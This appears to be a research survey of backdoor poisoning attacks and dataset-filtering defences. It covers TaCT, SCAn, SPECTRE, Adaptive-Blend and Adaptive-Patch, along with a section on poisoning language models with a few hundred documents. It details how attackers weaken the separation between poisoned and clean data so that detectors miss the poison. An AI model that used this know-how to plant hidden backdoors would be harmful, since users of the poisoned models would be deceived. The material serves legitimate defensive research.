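Tang and colleagues planted backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier trained on GTSRB, using a small box as the trigger. They added the box to 200 images from a single class and relabelled them as the target class, which altered 0.5% of the dataset. The trained network classified 99.6% of triggered images from that source class as the target. It did the same for 54.6% of triggered images across all 43 classes, although only one class had supplied the poisoned data.

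They then pasted the box onto random images that belonged to none of the classes, and the network assigned 98.7% of these to the target class. With no traffic sign in the image to counteract it, the trigger almost always determined the network's prediction.

Poisoning images from more classes made the backdoor work on more images than poisoning additional images from the same class did. The percentages below are the share of triggered images from all classes that the network classified as the target class.

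| Poisoned images | All from one class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

The features fit the same explanation. In a network without a backdoor, triggered images from two different source classes were easy to separate from clean images of the target class. In the backdoored network, the triggered images from the two source classes partly merged but stayed separate from the clean target images. The trigger had overridden much of the difference between two kinds of traffic sign, so the triggered images formed a group that a dataset filter could find.

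### The targeted contamination attack

Tang and colleagues reasoned that the trigger would lose this dominance if it worked only on images from certain classes. Such a trigger is source-specific, whereas a source-agnostic trigger works on images from any class. In their example, a face-recognition system identifies one crooked administrator as the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but still recognises everyone else who wears it.

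In a targeted contamination attack (TaCT), the attacker takes payload samples from a chosen source class and adds correctly labeled cover samples from a few other classes.

Without cover samples, the network can fit the poisoned data by assigning every image with the trigger to the target class. Training with cover samples penalises this rule because it misclassifies all of them. To fit both payload and cover samples, the network has to respond to the trigger only when features of the source class are also present. The features of a payload sample therefore have to keep information about what the image shows.

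A small number of cover samples made the trigger largely source-specific. On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues used payload samples equal to 2% of the dataset and cover samples equal to 0.1%, or about 40 images. The network classified 97.0% of triggered images from the source class as the target class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover samples, the rate for other classes fell to 4.7%. In the earlier tests, which used a similar number of payload samples from one class and no cover samples, the rate was about 60% across all classes.

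Tang and colleagues also tested the attack on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MegaFace, a dataset of faces. With the box trigger, the attack succeeded on 98.1% to 98.5% of source-class images across all four datasets, and accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of a backdoor-free network's.

In two-dimensional plots of the target class's features, payload samples formed a separate group under an ordinary attack but mixed with the clean images under TaCT because of its cover samples. A small box trigger in the centre of the image mixed them most thoroughly, but the same trigger without cover samples did not get past the earlier detectors.

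The argument explains why the trigger stops dominating the features, but not why the remaining features should match those of the target class. The network still has to move payload samples away from clean images of their own class, but nothing in the training data requires those samples to land among the target's clean images, and in later tests they often did not.

### Why four detectors failed

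Tang and colleagues tested TaCT against four defences. Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse examine whole classes, while STRIP and SentiNet screen single inputs after deployment. In the GTSRB tests, payload samples from one class made up 2% of the dataset, and cover samples from two other classes made up 1%. For the two class-level defences, they trained 1,376 networks, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers.

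The table gives the share of clean classes or clean inputs that each detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the bad ones. The last two rows are for SCAn, the detector Tang and colleagues built in response.

| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary attack | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
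| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| SCAn, on classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, on single inputs | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

TaCT's trigger does not affect images from most classes, so Neural Cleanse cannot find a small pattern that pushes every image into the target class. At its standard threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged 3,185 classes across the 1,376 networks, only 89 of which were real targets. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues varied how often a trigger worked across all classes. The reconstructed pattern shrank as that rate rose, but became unusually small only when the rate reached about 50%.

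STRIP blends the incoming image with randomly chosen images and checks whether the network's prediction becomes uncertain. A dominant trigger survives the blending, so the prediction stays stable, which is a sign of an attack. TaCT's trigger also needs the source class's features, which blending damages. STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB, probably because a random image is more likely to come from the source class when there are only ten classes. Tang and colleagues then helped STRIP by blending only with images from the source class, but it still wrongly flagged 54.2% of clean inputs on GTSRB and 11.3% on CIFAR-10.

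SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that matters most to the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the pasted part changes most of their labels, SentiNet treats it as a trigger. Even though Tang and colleagues assumed that the defender had located the trigger exactly, pasting it onto images from other classes changed few labels, just as pasting a harmless patch would.

Activation clustering never tests the trigger, so it fails for a different reason. Under TaCT, its 2-means split of the target class no longer separated payload samples from clean ones. A shortage of poison cannot explain this, because GTSRB classes average about 910 images and 800 payload samples made up nearly half of a typical target class.

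Tang and colleagues argue that spectral signatures would also fail, because they regard the method as a special case of activation clustering, but they omitted the result for lack of space. Later measurements only partly support their claim.

### How SCAn separates identity from variation

SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyser, also looks for a class that consists of two groups. It differs from activation clustering in using the other classes to work out how a normal class varies. Tang and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that an image's feature vector is the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image of the class, and a variation, which differs from image to image:

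*r* = *μ_t* + *ε*

Here *r* is the feature vector, *μ_t* is the identity of class *t*, and *ε* is the variation. In face recognition, the identity covers features such as eye colour, and the variation covers pose and expression. SCAn also assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every clean class, so what it learns about smiles from some people also applies to others.

A poisoned target class breaks the pattern because it has two identities, one for its clean images and one for the payload samples. SCAn looks for such a class in the following steps:

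1. Run the suspect network on a small set of clean images and on the whole training set, and record the features.
2. Use the clean images to estimate two covariance matrices, *S_μ* for how identities differ between classes and *S_ε* for how images vary within a class. The method is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between splitting each feature vector into identity and variation using the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices from those parts.
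3. Describe each class in the training set as a single group with one identity, *μ_t*.
4. Describe the same class as two groups. Start with a random split, estimate an identity for each group (*μ₁* and *μ₂*), and compute the direction *v* = *S_ε*⁻¹(*μ₁* − *μ₂*), which separates them best. Reassign each image according to its position along *v*, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
5. Measure how much better two groups fit than one, using a likelihood-ratio test.
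6. Flag any class whose score is far above those of the other classes.

The score in step 5 is:

*J_t* = Σ [ (*r* − *μ_t*)ᵀ *S_ε*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ_t*) − (*r* − *μ_j*)ᵀ *S_ε*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ_j*) ]

The sum runs over all images in the class, and *μ_j* is the identity of the group that contains the image. Each term is a squared distance measured in units of normal variation. The score is the total reduction in squared distance when the class is treated as two groups instead of one.

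Two groups always fit better than one, even in a clean class, so SCAn compares each class's score with the others. It finds how far the score is from the median over all classes, divides by the typical distance from that median, and flags the class if the result exceeds *e*², or about 7.4.

### What the other classes add

An invented example shows why this works when clustering a single class fails. Suppose a feature vector has two entries. In every clean class, images spread with a standard deviation of 10 along the first entry and 1 along the second. In the target class, the payload samples lie 5 units from the clean images along the second entry.

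2-means minimises the distance from each point to the centre of its cluster, so it cuts the class in half along the first entry, where the points spread most. Both halves contain the same share of poison. SCAn measures the normal spread from clean images and divides each distance by it. A gap of 5 along the second entry is then five standard deviations wide, and the best split falls between the payload and clean samples.

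A defender cannot estimate the normal spread from the target class alone because the poison distorts it. If half of the class were poisoned, the standard deviation along the second entry would rise from 1 to about 2.7, and the defender could not tell whether the class was poisoned or just naturally more varied. The defender can tell by comparing it with the other classes, which change little when an attacker poisons only one.

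The amount of poison still affects SCAn's score. If SCAn finds the correct split, the score *J* is about *n* · ε(1 − ε) · *d*², where *n* is the number of images in the class, ε is the poisoned share of the class and *d* is the gap between the two groups in units of normal variation. The factor ε(1 − ε) is about 0.25 when nearly half of the class is poisoned, as in Tang and colleagues' GTSRB tests. It is 0.028 for 150 payload samples in a CIFAR-10 class, so the same gap adds about one-ninth as much to the score per image.

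The assumption that all classes vary in the same way suits faces and traffic signs better than general photographs, since a cat can hold poses that a truck cannot. Tang and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in MegaFace, where classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

### Clean data and attempts to evade SCAn

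SCAn needs some images that the defender trusts. Tang and colleagues used 10% of the dataset in their main tests and 1,000 images in the comparison above, but found that 0.3% of the dataset (about 120 images, or fewer than three per class) was enough to detect TaCT on GTSRB. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the trusted images were poisoned.

They also looked for ways to beat their own detector. To test whether an attacker who knew *S_ε* could design a trigger that hides within the normal variation, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The matrices of any two networks differed by about as much as the size of the matrices themselves, so an attacker could learn little from a substitute network. They then adjusted a trigger step by step to lower SCAn's score, training a new network each time. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics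 processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully.

Attacking many classes at once worked better, because SCAn flags only a class that stands out from the rest. When SCAn had clean data equal to 1% of GTSRB, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight triggers, each with its own target. With 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 classes. Tang and colleagues argue that an attack on more than half of the classes would be noticeable. In their ImageNet test, such an attack lowered clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, and its success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

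This argument did not hold on CIFAR-10. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, targeted five of the ten classes with a single blended trigger. Clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% when the attack had one target, and the attack success rate was 91.6%. SCAn detected none of the poisoned samples. The attack altered a large share of the dataset, 10%, but accuracy did not drop enough to reveal it.

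### Later tests of TaCT

Qi and colleagues retested TaCT on CIFAR-10 in 2022, using 150 payload samples, 150 cover samples and standard data augmentation (random flips and crops). In a plot of the features, the poisoned and clean images of the target class were still visibly separate. TaCT's silhouette score was 0.287, where a higher score means clearer separation. It hid its poison better than an ordinary patch trigger, which scored 0.474, but less well than a plain blended trigger, which scored 0.261 without cover samples.

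Without a defence, TaCT's attack success rate (ASR) was 96.5%. SCAn removed every payload sample along with 4.9% of the clean data, and the ASR after retraining was 0.5%. SPECTRE, a 2021 filter that measures the normal spread of a class in a way that outliers cannot easily distort, also removed every payload sample. It removed only 0.2% of the clean data and left an ASR of 1.7%.

The two 2018 filters did worse, as Tang and colleagues had predicted. Spectral signatures removed 62.9% of the payload samples, but the ASR after retraining was 96.4%, so about 55 surviving images were enough to plant the backdoor again. Over three runs, activation clustering removed an average of 33.1% and left an average ASR of 65.2%, which suggests that it caught nearly all of the poison in one run and none in the other two.

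These figures slightly favour the defender. Qi and colleagues noticed that augmentation could change a filter's performance, so they trained networks with and without it and reported the better result for each filter.

Qi and colleagues also gave TaCT smaller budgets, and SPECTRE still removed every payload sample when there were only 50 or 100. They then borrowed an idea from their own attacks, using four different weakened triggers in the training data and a stronger one at test time. SPECTRE removed 90% of 50 payload samples, 95% of 100 and 99.3% of 150. They see TaCT's restriction to particular classes as the main difference from their own method, which draws regularisation samples at random from every class.

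Other teams got conflicting results, particularly for SCAn. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset, while Yang and colleagues poisoned between 0.2% and 2%, not counting cover samples. The table shows the share of TaCT's payload samples that each filter removed. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

| Test | Payload share of dataset | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
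|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qi and colleagues, GTSRB | 0.3% | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 29.8% | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 15.5% | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2% | not tested | not tested | missed the class | 91.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | not tested | not tested | missed the class | 85.2% |
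| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 0.2% | not tested | not tested | missed the class | 89.0% |

Activation clustering's failures at a 10% poisoning rate are weak evidence about TaCT, because the method also found none of the poison from an ordinary patch trigger in the same CIFAR-10 tests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poisoning rate caused the failures, since half of the target class is then poisoned and the smaller of two clusters no longer indicates the poison.

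The conflicting results for SCAn on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 payload and 1,500 cover samples, and SCAn caught TaCT with no false alarms at the 95% setting. Yang and colleagues later used the same numbers of samples, but SCAn could not identify the target class.

However, the studies used different networks and different amounts of clean data. Tang and colleagues used a small network with 84.9% accuracy and 1,000 clean images. Yang and colleagues used 300 clean images and ResNet-18, whose final features have 512 entries. A covariance matrix for 512 entries has more than 130,000 separate values, too many to determine from 300 images. Yuan and colleagues gave SCAn 100 clean images with a similar network, and it still found all of TaCT's poison when 10% of the data was poisoned. But when 1% was poisoned, it picked out the target class in fewer than 20% of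 their networks across eight attacks. Having few clean images may therefore matter most when there is also little poison.

Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, SCAn missed the target class of a plain patch attack at 1% as well as that of TaCT, so TaCT was not especially difficult for SCAn in these tests.

Post-2021 detectors gave mixed results against TaCT. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, Beatrix removed 75.9% of the payload samples, but also 20% of the clean images. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it removed 46.5% of the payload samples on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% on CIFAR-100. Confusion training, which mixes deliberately mislabelled clean images into training, removed 82.7% to 99.5% across their three datasets. SCR, their own detector, removed at least 99.8% on all three, though on CIFAR-10 it also removed 5.9% of the clean images, its highest false positive rate against any attack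 in the main comparison.

Qi and colleagues' most striking result is on GTSRB, where SCAn and SPECTRE removed no payload samples, though they removed all payload samples on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures, the older and simpler filter, removed 97.5%, but it also removed many clean images, as it usually does on this dataset. It could not have ranked the poison so well unless the target class's features contained a usable signal.

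SCAn and SPECTRE probably failed because they didn't identify the target class. Spectral signatures deletes images from every class, so it doesn't need to identify the target. SCAn deleted no images, which means no class crossed its threshold, even though Qi and colleagues had lowered it from 7.4 to about 2.7. SPECTRE deletes images only from the class it scores as most suspicious, and every image it deleted was clean. Yang and colleagues' results support this explanation, since SPECTRE removed 85% to 92% of TaCT's payload samples when they gave it the target class.

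GTSRB makes it harder to identify the poisoned class because its classes vary greatly in size. SCAn sums its score over images, so a large clean class can score higher than a small poisoned one, and the 0.3% payload amounted to only about 120 images. The failure extended beyond TaCT. At the same payload rate on GTSRB, SPECTRE also removed none of the poison from two attacks that used no cover samples, one of them the plain blended trigger.

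## Low poison rates and robust covariance filtering, 2021

TaCT weakens the poison's signature by making the trigger depend on the source class, but an attacker can also weaken it by poisoning fewer images. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures, the 2018 filter that ranks images along the direction in which a class varies most, on CIFAR-10 backdoors with a one-pixel trigger. The target class had 5,000 clean images. When 500 poisoned images were added, the filter deleted 471 of them. With 250 poisoned images it deleted 103, and with 125 it deleted none, although 125 were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.7%.

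### Why a small share hides the poison

The covariance matrix of a class gives the variance of its features along every direction. Let Σ be the covariance of the clean images. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned images vary in the same way as the clean ones but have an average that lies a vector δ away. The average of the whole class then lies εδ from the clean average and (1 − ε)δ from the poisoned one. Weighting the squares of these two distances by the size of each group gives the variance that the poison adds along δ:

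(1 − ε) · ε²‖δ‖² + ε · (1 − ε)²‖δ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖²

The covariance of the whole class is therefore Σ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ. Spectral signatures ranks images along the top direction of this matrix. The worst case for the filter is a shift at right angles to the direction in which clean images vary most. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the clean images along that widest direction. If their variance along δ is small enough to ignore, the shift becomes the top direction only when

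‖δ‖ > σ₁ / √(ε(1 − ε))

The shift must exceed about 2.2σ₁ in Tan and Shokri's CIFAR-10 tests, where poison made up 31% of the target class, and about 5.9σ₁ with 150 payload samples, or 2.9% of the class. Below the threshold, the filter ranks images along a direction unrelated to the poison. Even above it, the poison may not separate cleanly, so the guarantee by Tran and colleagues requires a much larger shift, about 14σ₁ at 2.9%.

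The sudden failure in the one-pixel tests fits this formula. The threshold is 3.5σ₁ for 500 poisoned images, 4.7σ₁ for 250 and 6.5σ₁ for 125, so a shift of 4σ₁ would exceed only the first threshold. Hayase and colleagues also plotted the features and found that poisoned images often differ from clean ones along directions in which the clean images vary little.

An attacker can raise the threshold further by using several triggers. Hayase and colleagues gave each poisoned image one of three pixels and put all three on the test images. If the pixels shift the features by equal amounts in three unrelated directions, each direction contains only a third of the poison, and the threshold at 2.9% rises to about 10σ₁. Of 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures deleted 147 in the three-pixel attack and 471 in the one-pixel attack.

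### How whitening lowers the threshold

Whitening rescales the features so that the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. It replaces each feature vector *h* with Σ^(−1/2)(*h* − μ), where μ is the clean average. The covariance of the whole class becomes

*I* + ε(1 − ε)δ̃δ̃ᵀ, where δ̃ = Σ^(−1/2)δ

and *I* is the identity matrix. The widest clean direction no longer matters, because every clean direction now has the same variance. With unlimited data, any shift at all would make its own direction the top one.

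In the two-entry example used above for SCAn, the clean standard deviations are 10 and 1, and the poison is shifted by 5 along the second entry. At a poison share of 2.9%, this shift raises the variance along the second entry from 1 to only 1.7, while the variance along the first is 100. The top direction used by spectral signatures would therefore be the first entry unless the shift grew to about 59. After whitening, the variances are 1 and 1.7, so the top direction is the second entry.

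The poison must still stand out along that direction. If a filter deletes 225 images from a CIFAR-10 class and catches all 150 poisoned ones, the other 75 are the most extreme clean images, which lie more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the average if the features follow a normal distribution. If the poison is shifted by 5 standard deviations, nearly all of it lies beyond that point. If it is shifted by only 2.2, the filter would catch about half of it.

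A defender does not know the clean covariance, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class, poison included, would scale the 1.7 back down to 1 and erase the signature. Unlike SCAn, SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance from the suspect class itself, using robust statistics, whose estimates stay accurate when a small fraction of the data is corrupt. The theoretical error of these estimates grows with the poisoned share, so a low share makes the clean covariance easier to estimate even though it makes the poison harder to see.

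*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for this approach, assuming that clean and poisoned features both follow normal distributions and that the poisoned ones vary less. Under these assumptions, the whitened shift that the filter requires grows roughly with √log(1/ε), where ε is the poisoned share. When that share falls from 2.9% to 0.1%, the required shift grows by a factor of 1.4, while the threshold without whitening grows by a factor of 5.3. But the guarantee also requires on the order of *d*²/ε³ examples, where *d* is the number of features. For 50 features and a share of 2.9%, that is about 100 million examples. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000, so the evidence for SPECTRE on such datasets is experimental.

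### SPECTRE step by step

SPECTRE starts like the earlier filters, with a network trained on the suspect data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Hayase and colleagues took the features from a middle layer, where each image has 4,096 of them. For a given class, the filter then works as follows:

1. Subtract the class average and keep only the *k* directions in which the features vary most. A class of 5,000 images is far too small for a reliable estimate of a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows.
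2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images. The estimator looks for a combination of features that varies more than a normal distribution allows, drops the images with the most extreme values, and repeats until nothing varies too much.
3. Whiten all the images in the class with these estimates.
4. Give each image a quantum entropy score.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

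The score in step 4 comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). A filter that looks only along the top direction can miss outliers that lie in several different directions. The paper therefore scores an example *X* by

τ = (*X* − μ̄)ᵀ *U* (*X* − μ̄)

where μ̄ is the average and *U* is a matrix that gives each direction a weight. *U* is the solution to an optimisation problem that favours directions with high variance but also rewards a high quantum entropy, −⟨*U*, log *U*⟩, which is greatest when the weight is spread evenly. In SPECTRE the solution is

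*U* = exp(α*M*) / trace(exp(α*M*)), with *M* = (Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, including the poison, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. *M* measures how far the variance in each direction exceeds the clean value of 1, scaled so that the largest excess is 1.

The parameter α sets how concentrated the weights are. At α = 0 all directions have equal weight, and the score is proportional to an image's squared distance from the average. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess variance.

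The plain distance and the top direction failed in different tests. With 62 poisoned images and three trigger pixels, the poison stood out in only one direction, so the plain distance lost it among the ordinary variation in all the others. With 500 poisoned images and one trigger pixel, the plain distance worked but the top direction failed, because the poisoned images varied so widely among themselves that the top direction pointed 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages.

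The defender also has to choose *k* and find the target class. For each *k*, SPECTRE runs the whole procedure, whitens the class again using the images it kept, and computes the average score. It then chooses the *k* with the highest average. Across the attacks, choosing *k* this way removed 98.2% of the poison on average and never less than 87.1%. Fixing *k* at 100 removed 86.8% on average and only 4% in one case.

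SPECTRE repeats this for every class and treats the class with the highest average score as the target. It found the right class in every CIFAR-10 attack with an ASR above 33%. But CIFAR-10 classes are all the same size, and estimates from small classes contain more sampling noise. This may help explain why SPECTRE deleted only clean images in several of the GTSRB tests by Qi and colleagues.

### Results with few poisoned images

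Hayase and colleagues relabelled images of trucks as deer and compared SPECTRE with the two 2018 filters. Each of the table's last three columns gives the number of poisoned images one filter deleted, followed by the ASR after retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR without defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471, 0.4% | 375, 82.0% | 500, 0.0% |
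| One pixel | 250 | 89.4% | 103, 88.0% | 54, 90.4% | 249, 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0, 83.4% | 11, 84.2% | 122, 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147, 97.0% | 204, 96.3% | 486, 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 0, 34.8% | 4, 54.7% | 122, 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0, 91.6% | 16, 88.9% | 123, 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 62 | 74.4% | 0, 76.4% | 4, 72.2% | 62, 0.1% |
| Wave pattern | 31 | 31.8% | 0, 32.9% | 0, 44.0% | 28, 0.3% |

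With only 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of them, but the backdoor also failed, with an ASR below 0.5% for all the pixel and wave triggers. For these attacks, almost no amount of poison was both large enough to work and small enough to escape detection by SPECTRE.

The results for the other two filters need more caution. Hayase and colleagues trained one network per setting, and the ASR varied a lot between runs. In the three-pixel attack with 125 images, the ASR fell from 61.6% to 34.8% even though spectral signatures had deleted no poison. Their version of activation clustering also differs from Chen and colleagues' original, which can discard a whole cluster. An oracle picks the cluster with more poison, and the filter deletes only a random sample from it, to match the number of images that SPECTRE deletes.

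Removing parts of SPECTRE confirmed that the robust estimate matters. In a test with 125 images poisoned with the one-pixel trigger, filtering by quantum entropy scores without whitening found none of them. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised the number found to 51, and whitening with the robust estimate raised it to 124. The ordinary covariance hides the direction of the shift, but some poisoned images still lie unusually far from the average, which probably explains the 51 detections.

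SPECTRE did less well when Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of source and target classes. With 125 poisoned images and one pixel, it deleted between 118 and 125 of them for every pair. With three pixels, it deleted between 0 and 122, and fewer than half for five pairs. When the attacker relabelled dogs as cats, SPECTRE deleted one poisoned image, and the ASR after retraining was 66.8%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned features at an earlier layer than the one they examined. A low poison rate combined with several triggers could therefore already defeat SPECTRE in 2021, at least for some pairs of classes.

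### Plain blended poison at 50, 100 and 150 images

Qi and colleagues tested whether a low poisoning rate is enough by itself. They used a plain blended trigger on CIFAR-10, with no regularisation samples and the same trigger in training and testing, and cut the number of poisoned images to as few as 50. The second column of the table gives the value of the formula above for the resulting share of the target class.

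| Poisoned images | Shift needed without whitening | ASR without defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (1.0% of the class) | 10.1σ₁ | 69.7% | 84.0% | 8.7% |
| 100 (2.0%) | 7.2σ₁ | 81.4% | 97.0% | 5.3% |
| 150 (2.9%) | 5.9σ₁ | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |

Even with 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE left only about eight in the data, too few to restore the backdoor. Qi and colleagues had given SPECTRE the true poison rate. They concluded that a low poison rate was necessary but not sufficient for their own adaptive attacks.

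The other filters were far more sensitive to the poison rate than SPECTRE. With 150 blended images, activation clustering and SCAn removed none, and spectral signatures removed 53.8%. With 300, activation clustering removed 85.3%, SCAn 94.7% and spectral signatures 67.0%, while SPECTRE's removal rate rose only from 96.4% to 98.7%. Halving the number of poisoned images was therefore enough for a plain attack to evade both activation clustering and SCAn.

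SPECTRE's advantage does not hold on every dataset. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the data with a blended trigger. SPECTRE removed all of the poison, while activation clustering and SCAn removed none. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the blended poison, while activation clustering removed 84.8% and spectral signatures removed 70.9%. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also reports inconsistent results across datasets, though there the defender trains on a small set of synthetic images that summarises a larger one. The researchers ran SPECTRE only on the target class, so picking the wrong class cannot explain those failures.

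Missing a few poisoned examples also matters more when training continues for a long time, as it often does in federated learning, where a server trains one model on data that stays with many clients. Wang and colleagues found that when 3% of the clients were malicious, the ASR eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried on a dataset of handwritten characters. SPECTRE delayed this the longest, but the small amount of poisoned data that got through in each round was enough to plant the backdoor over 12,000 rounds.

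### Shrinking shares in language models

The share of poison can fall much further when the clean data grows and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

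If we take these figures as ε, the shift needed without whitening is about 170σ₁ for the smallest model and 790σ₁ for the largest. In theory, whitening avoids most of that increase, but Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with 1/ε³. With a fixed number of poisoned documents, doubling the clean data halves ε, so the guarantee requires eight times as many examples, but the defender has only twice as many. A pretraining corpus also has no labelled classes, so a defender would first have to divide it into groups small enough for the poison to make up a noticeable share of one of them.

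## The design of Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, 2022

By 2022, attackers who controlled training could mix the features of triggered and clean images, but attackers limited to poisoned data had only weakened the separation between them. Qi and colleagues asked whether backdoor poisoning always produces this separation, or whether an attacker who only supplies some of the training data can remove it. They designed two attacks to test this, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which they call adaptive because the designs take the dataset filters into account.

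Making the trigger subtler does not by itself remove the separation between poisoned and clean images. Qi and colleagues made poison-only versions of three attacks with inconspicuous triggers: WaNet's slight warp, a fake reflection and a faint wave pattern. All three needed a high poison rate, 2% of the training set, to create an effective backdoor. In plots of the features, the poisoned images still clustered separately from the clean ones.

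### Two explanations of the separation

Qi and colleagues based their design on two explanations of why the separation arises. One, the dominance explanation, builds on Tran and colleagues' argument that training amplifies the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to images of trucks and relabels them as birds. To fit these payload samples, the network needs a trigger signal that outweighs everything in the image that points to "truck". Clean birds lack this strong signal, so the payload samples form a separate group.

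If dominance is the cause, the network should represent triggered images from different classes similarly, and the trigger should work even when the image contains no recognisable object. Tang and colleagues had found both on traffic signs. Dominance also implies that a weaker trigger signal would narrow the gap between poisoned and clean images in latent space.

The shortcut explanation is that a network can fit the payload samples with one extra rule, such as "if the yellow square is present, answer speed limit", and leave the rest of what it has learned unchanged, because fitting these samples has little to do with recognising objects. Qi and colleagues take the term from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where a shortcut is a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. On this view, the separation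 should persist even with a faint trigger, as long as one simple rule fits all the triggered images, so an attacker who wants to remove it would have to make that rule fail.

The results for the three inconspicuous triggers fit the shortcut explanation, but they don't rule out dominance, because a network can amplify a faint pattern into a strong internal signal. Qi and colleagues offer both explanations as heuristics that may account for the separation, and they don't derive how large it should be under either one. Their main change to the poisoned data acts on both causes at once, so the success of their attacks can't show which explanation is right.

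Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) later formalized the dominance idea in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data. They then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and derive a detection algorithm with guarantees under that assumption.

### Regularisation samples and the conservatism ratio

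The attacker adds the trigger to randomly chosen training images, as in an ordinary attack, but does not relabel all of them. The conservatism ratio η sets the share that keep their true labels. For an image *x* with true label *y* and a target class *t*, the label in the poisoned dataset is

- *t*, with probability 1 − η
- *y*, with probability η

At η = 0 this is an ordinary backdoor attack. At higher values, the images with the target label are payload samples and the rest are regularisation samples. The first version of the paper, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), called the regularisation samples "cover samples".

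Regularisation samples address both explanations. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify every one of them, so the training loss would weaken the trigger's signal. The samples also break the shortcut, because many training images now contain the trigger but don't have the target label. The attacker chose at random which triggered images to relabel, so no simple rule can replace the shortcut. According to Qi and colleagues, the network has to fit a much more complicated boundary, using the ordinary content of the images as well as the trigger.

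### Why the image content stays informative

A short calculation shows how much the content matters. Suppose the attacker picks images at random from ten classes of equal size and applies the rule with η = 0.5. A triggered image from any class other than the target gets the target label half the time. A triggered image that already belonged to the target class carries the target label either way. The share of all triggered images with the target label is therefore

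(1 − η) + η/10 = 0.5 + 0.05 = 55%

The other 45% is spread over the nine remaining classes, at 5% each. With η = 2/3, the target's share falls to 40% and each other class has 6.7%.

The last two rows of the table compare two hypothetical networks. One is given only the fact that the trigger is present, and the other is also given the class of the object in the image. Both predict the label probabilities as well as their information allows. The loss is cross-entropy, which is 0 for a network that always assigns probability 1 to the correct label.

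| | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images of other classes with the target label | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| All triggered images with the target label | 100% | 55% | 40% |
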